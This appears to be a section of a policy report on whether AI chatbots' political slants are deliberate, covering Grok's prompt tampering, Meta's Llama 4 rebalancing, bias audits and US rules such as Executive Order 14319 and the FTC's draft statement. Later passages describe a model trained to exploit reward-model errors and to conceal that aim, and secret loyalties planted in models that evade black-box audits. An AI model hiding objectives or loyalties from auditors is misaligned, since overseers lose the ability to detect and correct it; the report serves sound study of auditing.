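Employees of the same company can have different aims, although this report has so far treated the developer as one person. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated subjects. When someone asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, Grok discussed attacks on white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The answers stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

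xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then announced that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X, made at about 3:15 that morning Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its "internal policies and core values", in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). It added that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompts and promised new checks on employees, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports.

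Whoever wrote the instruction intended Grok to talk about the subject, though probably not in reply to questions about baseball. Whether xAI intended it depends on what counts as a company's intention. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a company has a decision structure, consisting of its chain of responsibility and its rules for what counts as a company decision. In his view, an act is the company's own when it comes out of that structure and fits established company policy. By this test, if xAI's account is true, the May change was not xAI's own act, because the person who made it bypassed the review and broke company policy.

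Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), also put weight on procedure. They point out that a group's view can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three managers must decide whether to keep a misinformation filter. They agree to keep it only if it is accurate and if accuracy matters more than the risk of looking biased:

| | The filter is accurate | Accuracy matters more | Keep the filter |
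|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the managers vote directly on the filter, they drop it. If they vote on each reason and follow the result, they keep it, although two of the three would rather not. The company then has a policy, and a rationale for it, that only one manager fully accepts. Somebody who interviewed the managers separately could easily misjudge what the company was trying to do. (This may also be why Solana found so many motives at Google and no one in charge.)

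Other philosophers doubt that companies have intentions of their own. Manuel Velasquez argued in the 1980s that only the people inside a company can intend an act and bear moral responsibility for it. On his view, asking what xAI intended is a loose way of asking what its managers and staff intended, and their intentions may differ.

French's approach works less well when a company's official procedure differs from how it really makes decisions. SpaceDaily noted that Musk had earlier accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". If employees at xAI knew that the owner's wishes overrode the review process, a change that followed those wishes would be closer to a company decision than xAI admitted. No evidence shows that Musk ordered or approved the change. Grok told a user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, but it would probably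 have said this regardless of who wrote the instruction.

xAI's account gets some support from how clumsy the result was, since a considered attempt to influence opinion would hardly have answered questions about television companies and baseball with the same speech. It also removed the change quickly instead of adopting it. On the other side, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what happened to the people responsible. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a single employee for the instruction about Musk and Trump.

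That earlier incident counts against xAI even if its explanations of both incidents are true. By May, the company had known for three months that one employee could change Grok's politics without approval, so it was responsible for leaving a second change possible even if it didn't want one. After May, xAI published Grok's system prompts, which at least made later changes easier for outsiders to follow.

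### Grok's retuning in 2025

xAI did not disown the changes it made to Grok that summer. Musk repeatedly complained that its answers were too progressive and promised to fix them. In July, for example, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response" and wrote that he would "fix in the morning". The New Republic reports that the next day Grok named low fertility rates instead.

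The New York Times tested whether such changes added up to a political shift. Its reporters recreated older versions of Grok by using its developer interface with system prompts from the previous months, and asked each version 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder reports that when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under its May prompt. Under the prompt of 6 July, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Musk had complained in June when Grok told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support.

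By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to the Times' text quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The updates had moved about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. With 41 questions, that means at least 21 answers moved right and roughly 14 moved left. These counts don't show how far each answer moved, so the net shift could be larger or smaller than they suggest.

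The leftward moves are not good evidence that xAI had no political aim. Musk had said what he wanted, and some answers changed in that direction soon after he complained. The moves on abortion are better explained as side effects of xAI's attempt to change a whole political outlook with a few sentences. A developer can intend one political effect and accidentally cause others, including some it would dislike.

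The Times also tested a business version of Grok without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that most of the difference came from the prompt, which people at xAI chose to write, rather than from the underlying model.

One of the new instructions could look like a pretext. On 11 July xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". The wording mentions no party, and many people could support it as research advice. But Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" when it reached a conclusion he disliked, so there is reason to think he expected the rule to change Grok's conclusions. He may also sincerely believe that the mainstream media mislead people. Still, a pretext needs a hidden aim, and much of the aim here was public. Musk had been open about wanting Grok to be less "woke",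 although xAI described its goal as political neutrality.

The 2026 midterm study found that a later version, Grok 4.7, recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers. But Parikh found that it was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment, which one would not expect of a chatbot built to serve the party. Its choices also seem to have depended heavily on web search results. When Parikh switched off web search for 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. He couldn't rule out an instruction to favor Republicans, because every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers couldn't see or remove, as UA.News reports.

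### Whether balance is a partisan aim

Meta also set out to move a model's politics, but it described the goal as balance. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it stated in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that all leading language models had "historically" leaned left on debated subjects because of the training data available on the internet. Meta said it wanted to remove this bias and enable Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

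In the announcement, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and that the share of cases in which it refused unequally fell below 1%. Meta also said that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate it called comparable to Grok's. Meta did not publish the questions with these figures, so outsiders could not check what it had counted as a lean.

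Critics saw Meta's effort as a partisan project. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reported that experts thought Meta seemed to be catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI more than pursuing neutrality. 404 Media's *Facebook pushes its Llama 4 AI model to the right* objected that Meta had singled out left-leaning political bias, when much more research documents AI systems discriminating by race, gender and nationality. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* makes a similar complaint about the White House, accusing it of pressing companies to align their products with conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality".

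There is a good argument that Meta's aim was partisan. It believed its models leaned left, so it could balance them only by moving them to the right. Because that shift was the means to balance, Meta intended it. Meta also had to decide where the middle was. If it treated every dispute as having two equally good sides, it would favour whichever party was more often wrong about the facts.

But a company can intend to move a model to the right without intending to favour the right. A shopkeeper who repairs a scale that reads 50 grams too heavy helps his customers, though he may care only about the correct weight. Similarly, Meta's measure of unequal refusals should count a refusal that disadvantages Democrats just as it counts one that disadvantages Republicans. A company that wanted only balance would have left the models alone if they had already been balanced.

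The comparison with a scale is limited because people agree on what a kilogram is but not on where the political centre is. This hardly matters for refusals, where Meta has a strong claim to neutrality, because treating two equivalent requests alike is fair wherever the centre lies. The claim is weaker for the content of answers, where someone has to decide whether "both sides" of a question about climate or vaccines deserve equal space.

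Meta could also have had mixed motives. If it wanted balance mainly because the Trump administration did, it was trying to please a specific actor, and was closer to serving a principal than Google was with Gemini. The timing is consistent with that, but also with a company fixing a lean that researchers had reported for years. A better test would be whether Meta corrected a right-leaning Llama model as readily, since a company that wanted to please Republicans would have little reason to.

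## What an audit can show about intent

Outsiders can't see how Meta would have treated a Llama model that leaned to the right. They can only question the models that Meta released and compare the answers. This is called a black-box audit, because the auditor sees a system's inputs and outputs but not its training data, its internal workings or the company's records. A good audit can establish that a slant exists, how large it is and on which subjects it appears, but the answers alone rarely show whether anyone wanted it.

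### Matched pairs and the developers' own measures

The basic tool is the matched-pair test, in which an auditor makes the same request twice and changes only the party, candidate or side. For example, the auditor asks for a joke about a Republican senator who sleeps through hearings, then for one about a Democratic senator who does the same. It is safer to invent both senators, because a real one may be known for sleeping through hearings. The auditor also has to repeat the requests, because chatbots vary their answers. If a chatbot refuses 12 of 100 requests for jokes about Republicans and 8 of 100 about Democrats, the difference is small enough to be chance.

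Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automated this method in November 2025. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and other responses on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, so a pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

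Since Anthropic used its own model to grade its own models, it also tried OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, so Llama's low score depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as help. Anthropic also tested GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts and the other models with theirs, although it had found that system prompts can noticeably change the results. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, performs much like its predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity, a category that sounds broader than party politics.

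OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's test, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. One immigration question is worded as a complaint about "racist border militarization" and another as a claim that the country is being invaded. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions of its own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, where a lower score is better.

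Neither company's headline score shows which party benefits. A chatbot that encouraged every user's views, left or right, would do badly on OpenAI's measure without favouring either party, and Llama's 66% doesn't show which side got the worse answers. OpenAI did report that angry liberal questions made its models less objective than angry conservative ones did. That may be because the models lean left, or because OpenAI's liberal questions were more provocative, since the five versions differ in more than their politics.

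OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, almost 10% of the political responses could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

### The Washington Post's test and Stanford's raters

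An independent test in June 2026 produced less flattering results. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen political questions for The Washington Post and limited each answer to 30 words. He marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

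The Post asked every question five times and found that the balance of arguments stayed fairly stable, so the results didn't depend on a single answer. But OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, because Claude normally has more room for context.

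The 30-word limit is a serious weakness, since it barely leaves room for one argument and a chatbot might have presented the other side in a longer answer. But the limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because Gemini usually fitted both sides into the same space. Some of the questions were also poor tests of a left lean. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Few Republicans would support that either, so omitting the argument is weak evidence of bias towards Democrats. The Decoder raises a related doubt, that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus.

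Schaul's method also counts arguments without weighing them, so a chatbot that always mentioned both sides and always sided with the left would pass. In Anthropic's test, a chatbot that argues equally well for whichever side the user requests gets a high score, even if it sides with the left when the user requests neither. Claude's 95% in one test and 43% in the other could therefore both be accurate, even if the model version had not changed between them.

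The Post took its questions from a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, which *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes for Stanford's business school. To let the public judge what counts as slanted, the researchers had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

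Because the parties agree, these ratings are more convincing than a score from either party alone. They still measure perception, and Hall acknowledges that a correct answer can look biased and a wrong one can look neutral.

The two studies are most useful here when they find a slant that the developer clearly didn't want. Users in the Stanford study perceived xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, although Musk had promised the opposite. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "conservative principles", yet in the Post's test Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish team's tests of chatbots from rival American, French and Chinese developers in February and March 2026. The team concluded that the chatbots were biased and that people should not use them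 for political advice. When competitors share a fault, a common cause such as similar training text is more likely than each company separately deciding to bias its model.

### How far a slant should change anyone's mind

Because slants so often arise by accident, finding one adds little to the case that someone planted a loyalty. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little. Suppose that someone has planted a party loyalty in 20 of every 1,000 chatbots, or 2%. An audit finds a slant in 90% of those, and in 50% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.) The audit therefore flags 18 planted chatbots and 490 ordinary ones, and the chance that a flagged chatbot is a planted one is 18 in 508:

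P(planted | slant) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 3.5%

Finding a slant barely raises the probability of a loyalty, because a slant is only 1.8 times as likely with a loyalty as without one. Asking 100,000 questions instead of 1,000 would make the auditor more confident that the slant was real, but it wouldn't help identify the cause.

An auditor could then run a different test. If 60% of chatbots with a planted loyalty test positive and 3% of the others do, a positive result is 20 times as likely from a chatbot with a planted loyalty. Of the 508 slanted chatbots, about 11 with a planted loyalty and 15 without one would test positive, so a positive result raises the probability of a planted loyalty from 3.5% to about 42%. A negative result is less informative and lowers the probability only from 3.5% to 1.5%, because 40% of the chatbots with a planted loyalty also test negative.

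The calculation assumes that the second test adds new evidence. If both tests respond to the same general lean, the auditor is counting one piece of evidence twice.

The final probability also depends on the prior. With a prior of 10% instead of 2%, the same two positive results would give 80%. Someone who already distrusts a company and someone who doesn't can therefore read the same audit, do the arithmetic correctly, and still disagree about whether a loyalty is likely.

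### Tests that separate a rule from a loyalty

A test is worth a factor of 20 only if a party-blind policy and a hidden loyalty would lead to clearly different answers. To find such tests, imagine a rival to Gemini with the same public rule about varying the people in pictures. Unknown to the company, one of its engineers has also trained this rival to help the Democrats win elections. An auditor could give both systems the following tasks:

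| Task | Diversity rule only | Diversity rule and hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Draw Vikings in a longship | Varied crew | Varied crew |
| Draw the crowd at a Republican rally, then at a Democratic one | Varied crowds at both | Varied Democrats, nearly all-white Republicans |
| Draw an empty factory town under a Republican governor, then under a Democratic one | Two similar towns | A grimmer town under the Republican |
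| Summarise an invented expenses scandal, with the politician's party swapped | Two similar summaries | A milder summary for the Democrat |
| Repeat everything with the diversity rule switched off | Added variety disappears | Added variety disappears, but the favours to Democrats remain |

The Vikings, the sort of picture that made Gemini notorious, are useless for this purpose because both systems would draw them the same way.

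#### The rule's trigger and the party's interest

The rally is a better test because the rule conflicts with the party's interest. The diversity rule applies to any request for a crowd, whichever party is holding the rally, but a picture of a diverse Republican crowd might help the Republicans. A system that follows the rule will draw one anyway, whereas the loyalist has a reason to break the rule. The factory town contains no people, so the rule doesn't apply and any difference between the two towns must have another cause.

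The real Gemini's historical pictures appeared when the trigger was present, even though they gave Republicans something to campaign on. That is good evidence that party loyalty didn't cause those pictures, though it could still have affected other outputs.

Events sometimes help show whether a system is following a rule or favoring a party, even without an auditor's test. A system loyal to the Democrats would have had reason to support Joe Biden while he was their candidate, so Alexa's refusals to do so support Amazon's explanation that its list was outdated.

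A change of government can also help show intent. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted. If developers had been tuning their chatbots to please whoever held power, the chatbots should have changed more. But this isn't evidence against developers being loyal to the Democrats, who would have wanted the chatbots to stay as they were.

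In the Post's results, Grok leaned left on many subjects but gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder saw this as a sign of deliberate intervention. That is a reasonable inference, because an accidental lean would probably have been to the left. But the results don't show whether xAI wanted a conservative answer or Musk's own. An auditor could learn more by choosing subjects on which Musk and other conservatives disagree, such as visas for skilled foreign workers, which Musk has defended and many Trump supporters want to restrict.

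#### Tasks outside the policy

A rule for pictures can't explain a slant in written answers, such as Gemini's lectures about stereotypes, but the cause need not be party loyalty. A model can pick up progressive ways of speaking in training, and the Stanford and Post results suggest that a left lean in text is common.

The scandal summary is more informative, because an expenses scandal has nothing to do with progressive or conservative policy. If a chatbot is milder about the Democrat whether he supports or opposes his party's policies, its mildness is hard to explain as a belief in those policies. But news coverage in the training data might treat the two parties' scandals differently, and a model could copy that difference without anyone intending it. The evidence of loyalty is stronger if the chatbot also favours the party in many unrelated tasks, such as proofreading press releases or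 scheduling campaign events, and always does so in whatever way would help the party.

An audit may also miss a narrow loyalty. If the loyalty operates only under one rare condition, the chatbot could treat both parties fairly in thousands of unrelated tasks.

#### Removing the policy

Removing a policy is the cleanest way to establish that it caused a slant, because it allows the before-and-after comparison that defines a partisan effect. If Google had switched off its prompt rewriting (assuming it used any) and the Vikings had become white again, that would have shown that the rewriting caused those pictures. The refusals to draw white people might well have remained, since Raghavan attributed them to a general excess of caution. In the imaginary rival, the differences between the two parties would also remain, and the company would have a reason to look for a cause other than its diversity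 rule.

If a slant disappears when a policy is removed, the policy caused it, but the slant may still have been deliberate. Grok's system prompt, for example, included an instruction that protected Musk and Trump. Deleting the prompt would have ended the favourable treatment of both men, but someone would still have had to read the instruction to judge its purpose.

Outsiders can rarely run this test properly. Some developers offer their models without the usual system prompt, but in the 2026 midterm study every request to Grok carried hidden text that the researchers couldn't remove. Adding an instruction to be neutral, as the Stanford researchers did, is a different test, which shows that a few words can reduce a slant but doesn't show what caused it.

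### Looking for purpose in the records

Company records can contain more direct evidence of intent. American courts use a standard list of evidence to consider, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A non-profit developer wanted to build subsidised housing in an almost entirely white suburb of Chicago, and the village refused to rezone the land. The Court held that an unequal effect on racial minorities was a starting point but rarely proof of a discriminatory purpose. It told judges to also consider the history behind a decision, the events that led up to it, departures from the usual procedure or criteria, and what the decision-makers said at the time.

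The village won on the constitutional question. It had zoned the land for single-family houses in 1959, long before anyone proposed the project, and the Court said the case would have been very different if the village had suddenly rezoned the land in response to the plan.

For an AI system, matched-pair results are the evidence of unequal effect. The system's history would include earlier interventions and the complaints that followed them. xAI's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump makes the unauthorised change in May harder to dismiss as an isolated event, though it doesn't show that the same person or motive was behind both.

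Change logs can establish the sequence of events. A log could show whether anyone edited Grok, and who, between Musk's complaint about its answer on Western civilization and the new answer a day later. Alexa's list resembles the village's old zoning, because Amazon wrote the list before the event that made it favour one side.

A departure from procedure is ambiguous evidence of intent. The bypassed review at xAI in May 2025 suggests that whoever made the change had a purpose the reviewers might not have approved, but also that the company as a whole was not behind it. Google's shortened safety review for Bard looks more like haste than an attempt to help any political side.

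Departures from a company's usual criteria can be stronger evidence of partisan intent. If a company has always chosen the most accurate of its candidate filters, but once picks a less accurate one that flags far more Republicans, its internal reviews should contain a reason. If they don't, politics becomes a more plausible explanation.

Statements from the time of the decision are usually the best evidence of intent, including system prompts, comments in internal reviews, and the guidelines that developers give to people who rate a model's answers. A guideline telling raters to mark down criticism of a named senator would come close to proving an intention to protect her. Thousands of ratings that favour her would be much weaker evidence if the raters had no such guideline. Training data falls between the two. A batch of invented conversations that all praise the senator is suspicious, and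 if there is a record of who added it, investigators can question that person.

Internal messages written after a company discovers a slant can reveal as much about intent as the evidence on the Court's list, although the list doesn't include how a company responds to such a discovery. The messages would show whether engineers offered a version without the slant and why managers accepted or rejected it. They might also show that managers worried only about the publicity.

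Under *Arlington Heights*, a village that acted partly from racial bias can still defend its decision by proving that it would have decided the same way without that bias. Developer C, the hypothetical developer who valued diversity and the slant equally, could make the same defence. Diversity was worth 3 to him, more than the 2 he lost in accuracy, so he would have adopted the policy for diversity alone. Developer B could not make this defence, because diversity was worth only 1 to him. To check such a claim, an auditor would need records of the alternatives each developer considered and the reasons he gave for his choice.

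### An audit with a known answer

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of how much access to records helps auditors. One group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four other teams to discover it.

The researchers made up 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude that reward models really made these mistakes, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it not to admit what it was doing. Claude then exploited the other five as well, which showed that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits. That aim had nothing to do with politics, but the same reasoning applies to looking for a partisan slant in tasks that a policy never covered.

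Three of the four teams could examine a sample of the training data, and all three worked out the aim. The fastest needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. The teams also had an advantage that real auditors might lack, because a small set of training documents explained everything wrong with the model. Someone who slants a model through many small data choices might leave no such obvious evidence.

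Some teams also looked inside the model for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. While the model was adding chocolate to a recipe, features for cooking were active, but so were features for reward models' mistakes. Anthropic switched the features for these mistakes on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Searching the training data for similar recipes would not have revealed this cause, because it would have found only more recipes.

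A political audit could use the same method. Suppose a feature representing the Democrats' election prospects were active while a chatbot summarised a scandal, and switching it off made the summary harsher. That would be much better evidence of partisan loyalty than the summary alone, but it would still be evidence about the model, not its maker. Anthropic planted the hidden aim to give auditors practice, and the teams that found it could not have learned why it was there from the model's behaviour.

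Black-box methods look even weaker against loyalties designed to be hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that such audits mostly missed narrow loyalties planted in test models, even when the auditors knew whom the models were meant to serve. A clean result from questioning a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it. In the same study, checking the training data helped detect the loyalties.

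### When records are missing or staged

Records can be missing for innocent reasons. Companies delete old logs to save money, and a small team may never have written down why it chose one dataset over another. A missing record is more suspicious if the company's own rules required it and every similar decision was recorded.

American courts face the same problem with lost emails. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a court may let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if the court finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. This protects people who were merely careless, but the court must still decide a different question about intent.

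Staged records are harder to deal with, because someone who adopts a policy as a pretext will want the file to contain a respectable reason for it. Suppose honest developers leave a memo about accuracy 80% of the time and dishonest ones 60% of the time. In the earlier example, finding such a memo would lower the probability of a planted loyalty only from 42% to about 36%. A memo is stronger evidence if its author had no reason to expect an investigation, or if it includes test results that another team can reproduce.

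An auditor can also check whether the company acted on its stated reason. If a filter was supposed to improve accuracy, the company should have measured accuracy after the launch and changed the filter if it performed badly. Keeping up a false reason this way for years would take a lot of work, although a company might do it for a large enough political benefit.

An audit sometimes can't determine intent, even when the records are complete and honest. Developer A wanted only diversity, while developer C also counted on the slant. If nobody offers them a version without the slant, and C never writes down what he likes about it, their chatbots and records will be identical.

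## Whether rules should turn on intent or on effect

If a regulator bans only deliberate slants, it has to tell developer A from developer C, even if their chatbots and files are identical. Banning all slants avoids that problem but would also punish accidents, such as Amazon forgetting to add a name to a list. The United States has rules of both kinds. Its newest federal rules on political bias in AI are mostly about intent, although at least one agency that applies them has begun to look at effects.

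### The order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that it is a nonpartisan tool whose developers do not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its answers. A vendor that violates these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its federal contract and have to pay for the model's removal. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to private customers.

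The ban on encoded judgments exempts those that the user asks for or can readily see. A chatbot may therefore write a speech for a gun-rights rally on request. A developer may also build in a political view openly, and the order lets vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. An openly conservative chatbot might comply with this part of the order, but it would be hard to call it a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, which the order also requires.

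The order's first example of a biased model is clearly Gemini, although the order doesn't name it. It describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". The order thus attributes the inaccurate images to a deliberate trade-off. Google has admitted the diversity policy, but by Raghavan's account the company overlooked historical requests, so it never weighed diversity against accuracy for them.

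Whether Google would have broken the rule, had it applied in 2024, depends on whether one examines its diversity policy or the images of Vikings that resulted. Google intentionally encoded the policy, which the White House regards as ideological, but says it did not intend the images.

The order's wording is also not neutral between the parties, because it names DEI as a "dogma" but no conservative equivalent. An agency could still apply the order evenly, but vendors can tell from the wording which kind of slant worries the government most.

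### What agencies ask vendors to disclose

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies should carry out the order. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, issued the document as memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. It repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI".

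Every vendor of a language model must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, including matched pairs on political topics. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the laws of any non-federal government, which would include US states. The memorandum discourages agencies from demanding model weights.

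Vendors don't have to explain in any of these documents why they adopted a policy. An agency could use the documents to find a slant, and a system prompt might reveal its purpose, but the memorandum doesn't set up any inquiry into motive.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May 2026 to the department's contracting staff, goes further towards an effects rule. Its standard contract clause defines a neutral system as one that, by default, "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A vendor could breach that clause without intending any bias. The letter exempts the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate the department's sites, because the department had not yet worked out the complications that research raises.

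OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, but they need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, considers this a massive loophole because most leading developers already had contracts. xAI, for example, agreed in September 2025 to provide Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told OMB that Grok violated the order, citing its remarks about "white genocide" and the Holocaust. The government kept expanding Grok's use. Agencies may have had other reasons for keeping a nearly free product, but if they don't apply a neutrality rule to a well-documented case, other vendors have little reason to fear it. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

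### Deliberate steering, whatever the motive

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, published a draft policy statement that would reach private customers too. It is aimed at companies that distort their systems' answers to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives" (FTC, 2026). Both FTC commissioners voted to seek public comment.

*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the theory. AI companies have told consumers, in words or by implication, that their systems try to do what the user wants, so a company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal misleads them. Ordinary hallucinations, in which a model makes things up because of technical limits, do not count as steering. A company can avoid liability by telling users about the steering, but a sentence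 in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

The FTC's proposal applies only to deliberate acts, but it treats them alike whatever the motive. According to aicentral's *The Hidden Agenda*, the FTC lists four possible motives: the company's convictions, state anti-discrimination law, public pressure over inflammatory answers, and employees' political agendas. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) adds that steering also includes avoiding controversial topics or trying to limit legal exposure.

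This would spare the FTC the hardest question about developers A, B and C, which is who wanted the slant, because all three adopted an undisclosed policy that made pictures less accurate. The drawback is that the FTC might accuse a company of deception over a party-blind policy, such as declining to discuss candidates.

The table applies three of these rules to cases from earlier sections, supposing that each rule covered the product:

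| | Gemini's diversity policy | Alexa's missing refusal for Harris | A planted party loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order's ban on encoded judgments** | Breach, if varying people is an ideological judgment | No breach | Breach |
| **Energy Department's clause** | Breach, if the pictures systematically favour a viewpoint | Breach | Breach, but someone has to detect it |
| **FTC's proposal** | Probable breach, because users didn't know of the policy | Unclear: refusing was steering, but omitting a name was not | Breach |

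The comment period closed on 31 July. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) still described the statement as a proposal in mid-September, as did The New Republic in December. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, asked the FTC to adopt the statement in full, according to CyberScoop. The International Center for Law and Economics objected that it reaches beyond false advertising into speech that the First Amendment may strongly protect.

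The proposal is strongest where a company has made an explicit promise. If a developer advertises a neutral chatbot and deliberately instructs it to lean left, the FTC can compare the advertisement with the instruction. Where the promise is only implied, someone must decide what ordinary users expected, and terms such as "accuracy" and "objectivity" have no settled meaning for a question about abortion. Arnold & Porter expects companies to challenge those terms as too vague.

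### Two answers in discrimination law

American courts have faced the same choice in cases about race. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a North Carolina company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. Lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives. The company had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to job performance, and workers hired before the requirements were performing satisfactorily without meeting them.

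*Washington v. Davis* (1976) gave the opposite answer under the Constitution. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., failed a verbal ability test about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that this disparity alone did not make the test unconstitutional and that the applicants had to show a discriminatory purpose. The majority worried that a constitutional rule based on effects would endanger many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden one race more than another. *Feeney* later defined what counts as a discriminatory purpose.

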